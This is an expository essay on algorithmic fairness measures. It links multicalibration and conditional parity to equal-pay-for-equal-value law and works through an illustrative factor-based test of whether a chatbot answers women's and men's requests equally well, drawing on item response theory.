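Here v is the score, pᵢ is person i's true probability of repaying, and α is the error allowed. If a pattern in the lender's data, such as steady savings, identifies the 20 good borrowers, they form one of the groups, and the lender has to score them at about 90%. The learning algorithm searches for groups with inaccurate scores and corrects them until it finds no more. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this causes almost no loss of overall accuracy, whereas making error rates equal across groups can reduce it.

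Their method can find groups that nobody thought to name, but it treats the outcomes in the data as correct. The researchers acknowledge this, noting that a group's salaries "may be lower due to historical discrimination". An employer's system for predicting wages could satisfy multicalibration by predicting 12 pounds for meal supervisors and 15 pounds for park supervisors. Both predictions would be accurate, but neither would show whether the wages were fair. The employer would be making the same mistake as one that fits its job evaluation weights to existing pay.

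Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts that fairness requires calibration. If past sexism has left more men than women qualified for a job, a man whom an employer rates as qualified is more likely to be qualified than a woman with the same rating. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would not call that hiring process unfair, and sees no reason to judge an algorithm differently. The argument depends on an intuition about hiring that some people may not share, but it is a reasonable warning against treating calibration as a complete definition of fairness.

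### Parity among people with the same score

Conditional parity differs from demographic parity in requiring equal outcomes only among people who are alike on some legitimate factor. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) includes a formula equivalent to this one:

P(O = 1 | S = 1, L = ℓ) = P(O = 1 | S = 0, L = ℓ)

O is the outcome, S marks the two groups, and L is the legitimate factor, which the tester holds fixed at each value ℓ. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), courts would detain equal shares of Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions.

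Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders proposed the idea in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* because existing methods tried to remove the entire gap between groups, even when a factor such as education explained part of it. Deciding which factors are legitimate is difficult. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) accepts any factor that ethics, the law or both can justify, but people can still disagree much about which factors qualify.

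Holding the right factor fixed can expose discrimination that an employer or university might otherwise explain away. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a London medical school whose software learned from past decisions to reject applications with poor English. Because those applications came more often from non-native speakers, the software also learned to mark applicants down for their birthplace and address. It continued to do so after non-native speakers' English had improved. Comparing applicants with equally good English would have revealed a remaining gap that the school could not have blamed on language.

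Equal pay for work of equal value is a form of conditional parity in which the legitimate factor is a job's point total, V:

average pay of women, given V = v, equals average pay of men, given V = v

The other ways of comparing pay use the same equation but hold something else fixed:

| What the tester holds fixed | The comparison | Nearest standard in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All women with all men | The overall gender pay gap |
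| The point total | Women and men whose jobs score the same in total | Equal pay for work of equal value |
| The level on every factor | Women and men whose jobs match on each factor | The American Equal Pay Act |
| The job itself | Women and men in the same job | Equal pay for equal work |

The law differs from this illustrative mapping in some respects. Courts compare particular people as well as averages, the law covers women whose work is worth more than a man's, and employers can justify a difference in pay. In statistical terms, a successful defence based on seniority adds seniority to the variables held fixed.

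A pay system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the jobs of librarian and refuse collector both score 500 points, and each employs ten women and ten men. Female librarians earn 14 pounds an hour and male librarians 16, while female refuse collectors earn 16 and male refuse collectors 14. Across the two jobs, women and men both average 15 pounds an hour, so the equal-value equation holds, although pay within each job breaks the equal-work rule.

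In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose a measure of this kind, "conditional demographic disparity", as the standard statistical evidence about automated decisions in EU discrimination cases. The tester checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the people a system rejects than of the people it accepts, then repeats the check within each level of a relevant factor.

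In a hypothetical lending example, a bank accepts 75% of high-income applicants and 25% of low-income ones, regardless of sex:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income: 20 women, 80 men | 15 women, 60 men | 5 women, 20 men | 20% | 20% |
| Low income: 80 women, 20 men | 20 women, 5 men | 60 women, 15 men | 80% | 80% |
| All applicants | 35 women, 65 men | 65 women, 35 men | 35% | 65% |

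Overall, women make up 65% of rejected applicants and 35% of accepted ones. Within each income level, the two shares are the same. A judge would still have to decide whether income is a fair basis for the comparison. If women in the area earn less because employers undervalue their work, holding income fixed would hide the effect of low pay on their access to credit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell intend the measure to support judges' decisions, not to replace them.

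A tester also needs enough people at each level of the factor. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) points out that measuring this disparity means checking every level separately, and that few existing methods can handle factors with many values. A job evaluation scale with 1,200 points has the same problem, since hardly any two jobs in a company have exactly the same score. Comparing pay within grades puts more people in each comparison.

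### When the score itself is biased

Conditional parity can only be as fair as the factor the tester holds fixed. Suppose a council pays every worker one pound a week for each point their job scores. The jobs that women mostly do score 500 on average and the jobs that men mostly do score 600, with some overlap, so women in these jobs earn 100 pounds a week less on average. But a woman and a man whose jobs have the same score earn the same, so the pay gap disappears once the tester holds the score fixed.

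Now suppose the factor plan left out emotional effort, which would have added 100 points to each of the women's jobs and nothing to the men's:

| | Women's jobs | Men's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score under the old plan | 500 | 600 |
| Average weekly pay | 500 pounds | 600 pounds |
| Pay gap at equal scores, old plan | None | None |
| Average score with emotional effort included | 600 | 600 |
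| Pay gap at equal scores, new plan | 100 pounds less | – |

Nobody's pay or duties have changed. Under the old plan, the 100 pounds looked like the result of less demanding work. Under the new one, it is unequal pay for work of equal value. More generally, the gap that the old plan conceals is:

hidden gap = r × (m_w − m_m)

Here r is the pay for each point, m_w is the number of points missing from the women's jobs, and m_m is the number missing from the men's. If counting emotional effort would also have added 40 points to the men's jobs, the hidden gap would be 60 pounds. If it would have added 100 points to both, there would be no hidden gap, even though the plan was incomplete. An omitted factor therefore causes bias only to the extent that one group's jobs require it more than the other's.

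An evaluator could create a false gap with the same calculation. If the women's jobs did not require more emotional effort, adding that factor would make fair pay look discriminatory. The pay data fit both plans equally well, so the council has to find out what the work involves to choose between them.

An AI tester who holds a score fixed faces the same danger. A lender might rely on a credit score that counts mortgage payments but ignores rent. Renters who have never missed a payment will then score lower than equally reliable homeowners. If one group mostly rents, the lender will reject its members more often, even though approval rates at each score will be the same for both groups.

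Unlike the council, the lender can compare its scores with repayment records. If borrowers from the group that mostly rents repay more often than other borrowers with the same score, the score is probably missing something. But this check covers only the people who got loans. Kilbertus notes that decision-makers often observe an outcome only after a particular decision, and a lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

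## A multi-factor comparability test for AI outputs, worked through

A tester could check whether a chatbot serves women as well as men by comparing its answers to requests with similar demands, much as equal pay law compares pay for jobs of equal value. Such requests would count as comparable even if their subjects differed, and their answers should be equally good. The requests, ratings and results below are invented for illustration.

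### Scoring two kinds of request

Suppose self-employed builders, mostly men, ask a chatbot whether a contract makes them liable for a delay (request A). Other users, mostly women, ask which medicines are safe to take while breastfeeding (request B). One company runs the chatbot, so it is responsible for any gap in quality and can correct it. This meets the single source requirement in EU equal pay law, and would do so even if the company sent the two kinds of request to different models.

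Reviewers rate each request from 0 to 5 on four factors: expertise (the specialist knowledge a correct answer needs), stakes (the harm a bad answer could do), reasoning effort (the steps needed to reach the answer), and ambiguity (how much the request leaves unclear). The weights are the EU toolkit's default weights for jobs, used here only as a starting point.

| Factor | Weight | A: level (points) | B: level (points) |
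|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 40 | 4 (32) | 3 (24) |
| Stakes | 35 | 3 (21) | 4 (28) |
| Reasoning effort | 15 | 3 (9) | 3 (9) |
| Ambiguity | 10 | 2 (4) | 1 (2) |
| **Total** | **100** | **66** | **63** |

If the tester sorts totals into ten-point bands, both requests fall between 60 and 69 and count as comparable.

With other weights they would not. If expertise counts for 60, stakes for 15, and the other two factors stay the same, A scores 70 and B scores 59, which puts them two bands apart. For these ratings, the difference between the totals is:

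V(A) − V(B) = (expertise weight + ambiguity weight − stakes weight) / 5

A company that wanted to avoid the comparison could choose the second set of weights and argue, plausibly, that people mainly use a chatbot for its knowledge. The tester could prevent this by fixing the weights before anyone sees the answers, but that would not show that the weights were right.

### Comparing the answers term by term

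Specialists then mark 200 replies to each kind of request. Accuracy is the share of replies with no factual error. Completeness is the share of points a reply covers, out of those a specialist would expect, averaged across replies.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The averages are equal, so a tester who looked only at them would find nothing wrong. A term-by-term comparison, like the one Julie Hayward won for her contract, shows that users who ask about medicines get a factual error more than twice as often. With 200 replies of each kind, the standard error of the accuracy gap is about 3.6 percentage points, so a gap of 12 points is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 of each, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the same gap would be inconclusive.

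Averages can hide similar differences in real tests. *WHBench* combines 23 criteria into one percentage, deducting five points for unsafe advice and one for a formatting failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, scored 67.1% and 66.8%. But 27.0% of Claude Sonnet's replies gave unsafe advice or left out something essential to safety, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. Better marks on other criteria made up for unsafe advice, despite the heavier penalty.

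Separate scores can also be more reliable. *WHBench* used two language models to grade the replies, and their grades agreed more on the separate categories (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on the overall verdicts (0.24). However, grades from two models may agree because the models share a bias.

The measures of quality must also suit both kinds of request. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) points out that refusing to answer a direct question may be poor service from a customer service chatbot but good service from a tutoring chatbot meant to make students work out the answer.

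Even a simple measure like accuracy can mislead. Suppose each of the chatbot's statements has a 2% chance of being wrong. A reply with five statements is free of errors 90% of the time, and a reply with 12 statements 78% of the time. These are the accuracy figures for A and B, so the whole gap could arise because the chatbot gives longer answers about medicines. The tester should also count errors per statement. An error in a long reply is just as bad for a user who acts on it, but the company would need to know the cause of the gap to fix the problem.

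### How much the gap matters for each group

The overall accuracy gap between women and men also depends on how often each group makes each type of request. If 80% of men's requests are type A and 80% of women's are type B, the gap is 7.2 percentage points. If both shares are 55%, the gap is 1.2 points.

Testers need evidence of these shares, because broad assumptions about what women and men ask may be wrong. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compares the topics of women's and men's conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. None of the differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) includes each use case's share of messages from people with typically masculine and typically feminine first names. Such categories are far too broad to separate questions about breastfeeding from other health questions, so a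 tester would need finer data.

### Why difficulty and stakes should not be added

Every factor in job evaluation strengthens the claim to pay, so adding them makes sense. The factors for requests have opposing effects. Expertise, reasoning effort and ambiguity make a request harder, which helps to excuse a worse answer, while higher stakes give the user a stronger claim to a good one. This complicates Peng and colleagues' analogy with pay, in which labour can include the complexity of the problems a worker is given.

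Adding the two together produces absurd matches. For example, it could match one user's request to explain a pun in a medieval Latin poem with another's question about whether a common painkiller is safe with their blood pressure tablets.

| Factor (original weights) | Latin pun: level (points) | Painkiller: level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 5 (40) | 2 (16) |
| Stakes | 1 (7) | 5 (35) |
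| Reasoning effort | 3 (9) | 1 (3) |
| Ambiguity | 1 (2) | 2 (4) |
| **Total** | **58** | **58** |

A test based on totals would show no unfairness if the chatbot answered both questions correctly 70% of the time. But the painkiller question is much easier overall, and a wrong answer could put someone in hospital, so people who ask it have good reason to expect better than 70%.

The tester could try to repair the total by reversing the difficulty factors, so that easier requests score more points. The total would then measure how strong a claim the user has to a good answer. With the original weights, B would score 58 and A 41. This gets the direction right, but the tester would still have to decide how much extra difficulty offsets how much extra risk. A very hard question with high stakes could get the same total as an easy question about something trivial, although no one would expect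 equally accurate answers to both. A company can respond to high stakes by checking answers more carefully or referring users to a professional, but this doesn't make the question easier, so difficulty and stakes are better scored separately.

### A finding that does not depend on the weights

Keeping them apart still allows some comparisons. Let h stand for a request's level on a difficulty factor, s for its stakes and q for one measure of the quality of the answers. The company has to justify a gap whenever:

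h(B) ≤ h(A) on every difficulty factor, s(B) ≥ s(A), and q(B) < q(A)

B needs less expertise and interpretation than A, and the same reasoning effort. More is at stake in B, yet its answers are less accurate. B is not harder on any factor, so no choice of weights can make it the harder request overall, even if the company gives expertise a weight of 60.

The rule resembles the one in *Mary Murphy and others v An Bord Telecom Eireann*, which allowed women whose work was worth more than a man's to claim at least his pay. Both rules apply without an exact match when the person who gets less has the stronger claim. In *Murphy*, an equality officer had to judge the overall value of the women's work, but here the tester only has to compare the requests factor by factor.

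The rule does not help the builders, who get less complete answers. Their requests are harder and have less at stake, so some loss of completeness may be reasonable. Hayward's male comparators could claim her better terms in turn, but the builders cannot claim the other group's more complete answers.

The company may still have a defence. Suppose lawyers and pharmacists answer the same requests without the chatbot and are accurate 95% of the time on A and 91% on B. That suggests B is harder in some way the reviewers missed. The extra difficulty would explain four points of the 12-point gap, and the company would still have to account for the other eight, just as a shortage of workers justifies only the part of a pay gap that it explains.

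The finding depends on the ratings, though not on the weights. A and B tie on reasoning effort at level 3, so if the reviewers moved B to level 4, B would be harder than A on that factor and the rule would no longer apply. A careful tester would repeat the comparison with every disputed rating changed.

Many pairs of requests would not qualify. If ratings on the four factors were unrelated and never tied, only one pair in eight would include a request with the stronger claim on all four. With 18 factors, only one pair in 131,072 would. Real ratings tend to rise and fall together and often tie, so the rule would apply more often, but each added factor gives the company another possible excuse. For pairs that don't qualify, the tester has to weigh one factor against another or accept that the comparison is undecided.

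### Rating what a request demands

The closest existing method to job evaluation for requests comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question makes on an AI system, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and every level has a definition and three examples. GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

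To check the ratings, five people scored a sample separately and then worked towards a consensus, much like a job evaluation committee. Their agreement before discussion averaged 0.83 across the scales (1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the consensus at 0.86 on average. This suggests that people and models can apply such definitions fairly consistently, though both could still undervalue the same demands.

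Zhou and colleagues estimate a system's ability on each scale and compare it with the demand on that scale, rather than adding the levels together. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would expect the system to fail because its second ability is too low. Extra ability on one scale does not make up for a shortfall on another, so this is a factor-by-factor comparison.

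None of the 18 scales measures stakes, so a fairness tester would have to add one that does. The tester would also have to decide which scales can excuse a bad answer. One of them, atypicality, measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books, tests or online. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* warns that women's health is underrepresented in research and therefore probably in the data used to train models. If atypicality counts as difficulty, a company could use that neglect to excuse giving women worse answers. The company can fairly reply that it did not cause the research gap, but it chooses its training data and can pay for more.

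Bias in the ratings could strengthen or weaken the women's complaint, whereas in job evaluation, overlooking a demand in women's jobs lowers their points and pay. If reviewers overlook something that makes women's requests hard, the chatbot's answers look worse than they should, which strengthens the complaint. Underrating the stakes of those requests weakens it. The EU toolkit's remedy for jobs is useful in both cases. In an example from EIGE, a logistics company scored "technical innovation", which mostly benefited men in its IT department, and the committee then added "continuous procedural adaptation" for the mostly female coordinators who handled last-minute changes. Reviewers of requests could look for similar gaps by asking people who often make each kind of request what a good answer has to take into account.

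### Item response theory

Researchers who design exams have another way to measure difficulty. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is, and how able each test taker is, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use this version of the formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination parameter, a, sets how sharply that chance changes as ability rises. If θ is one unit above b, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same a. Another version adds a guessing parameter, c, because someone who knows nothing can still get some multiple-choice questions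 right:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The theory works well when many test takers answer the same questions, because a question that both strong and weak test takers fail is probably hard. It cannot work with the answers of one chatbot alone. If the chatbot's ability is set at 0 and a at 1, its 90% accuracy on A gives a difficulty of −2.20 and its 78% accuracy on B gives −1.27. B appears to be harder by 0.93 units, but the only evidence for this is that the chatbot did worse on it. The formula reproduces both accuracy figures exactly because the difficulties were calculated from them, so the fit doesn't explain the gap. An employer makes the same mistake when it fits its job evaluation weights to current wages.

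*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that asking the same chatbot the same questions again may reduce random noise but does not add independent test takers. A tester needs many other models. Even with 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that estimates could be unstable. They used half the models to select the 25 questions with the highest discrimination, then recalculated their discrimination with the other half. On one benchmark, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination, though a statistical correction raised this to 68%.

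Even thousands of models may share the same weakness. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset. Newer models outside the sample were also less accurate on questions with higher estimated difficulty. This is good evidence that the questions were hard for language models in general. But if most models learn from data containing little about breastfeeding, they will do badly on questions about it, and the method will rate those questions as hard.

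Human judgements of difficulty avoid that problem but often fail to predict what is hard for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty estimates with measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and found mostly weak correlations. The number of steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another. A question that a pharmacist finds easy may therefore be hard for a chatbot for reasons unrelated to neglect, such as a need to count.

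The scales by Zhou and colleagues partly solve this problem. Reviewers rate a question's demands from its content, so the ratings do not change when a chatbot fails or when new models appear. The ratings also predict a model's success on unfamiliar tasks better than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tested. A fairness tester could use such ratings to decide which requests are comparable, then check the result with item response theory. If many models do much worse on B than its ratings suggest, either the reviewers have missed a demand or the models share a weakness, and someone has to examine the questions to find out which.

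### Matching difficulty across groups

Exam researchers also test whether a question is unfair to one group by looking for differential item functioning. *FairTree* (2026) gives the example of a question that is harder for women than for men of equal ability, and it adapts a method for finding such questions to audits of machine-learning models.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) apply the idea to translated questions. They gave 102 models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages and estimated the difficulty of each problem in each language. The order of difficulty was similar in German and Russian (correlation 0.72) but much less so in French and Telugu (0.19). They then chose the problems whose difficulty rank changed least between languages and used them as anchors to put English and each other language on one scale. Any remaining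 problem that became much harder or easier after translation was a sign of differential item functioning. They found that specific problems accounted for the instability between languages.

Translation matches difficulty well because the underlying problem stays the same. But the anchors remove from the comparison any disadvantage that affects a whole language. If every problem is equally harder for the models in Swahili, the method treats this as a general difference and flags none of the problems, even though Swahili speakers get worse answers.

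A question about breastfeeding can't be translated into one about building contracts. Testers could find closer matches within medicine. *WHBench* sorts its questions into four levels of difficulty, from recalling facts to reasoning with conflicting evidence, but has no matching questions about men's health. If clinicians wrote a men's health set using the same difficulty definitions and rated the stakes separately, a tester could compare a question about treating endometriosis with an equally demanding one about the prostate. The clinicians should rate both sets before seeing any model's answers.

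### Requests and applicants

The test so far applies to systems that answer requests. In hiring and lending, the case is a person, and the factors are that person's qualifications, income or past repayments. Each of these usually strengthens the claim to a job or loan, so adding them together makes more sense than adding difficulty and stakes. A lender could treat an applicant with a high income and few savings as comparable to one with a lower income and more savings.

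Scoring people is more like grading an exam than evaluating a job, because job evaluation ignores the worker's qualifications. In *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, Suk (2026) describes ability as a legitimate reason for groups to get different exam results, and a direct effect of group membership on the answer to a question as unfair. Suk also warns that tests for differential item functioning can detect a disparity but cannot explain it. A difference in scores may reflect a real difference in ability, a fault in the exam or both.

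A difference between groups also means something else when the cases are people. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) represents each applicant by a list of features, x, and their true productivity by f(x). If p(x) is the share of the advantaged group with those features and q(x) is the share of the disadvantaged group, the difference in average productivity is:

Σ p(x) f(x) − Σ q(x) f(x)

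Suppose strong applicants repay 90% of the time and weak ones 60%. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other are strong, their average repayment rates are 81% and 72%. Once the tester has accounted for bias in the choice of inputs, the outcome measure and the training procedure, the paper attributes such a difference to structural disadvantage. A lender that accurately predicts the difference is reporting a real gap in risk, even if that gap has an unjust history.

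No such argument applies to requests. Women who ask about breastfeeding are as entitled to a correct answer as builders who ask about contracts. The user's education or income should not be a factor, because people do not have to qualify for accurate information.

The ambiguity factor can bring such personal differences back into the test. People who have less schooling or are writing in a second language may describe the same problem less clearly. If reviewers rate their requests as more ambiguous, worse answers to them will count as justified. A tester could avoid this by rating the ambiguity of the underlying problem instead of the wording, then checking separately whether the chatbot asks a useful question when the wording is unclear.
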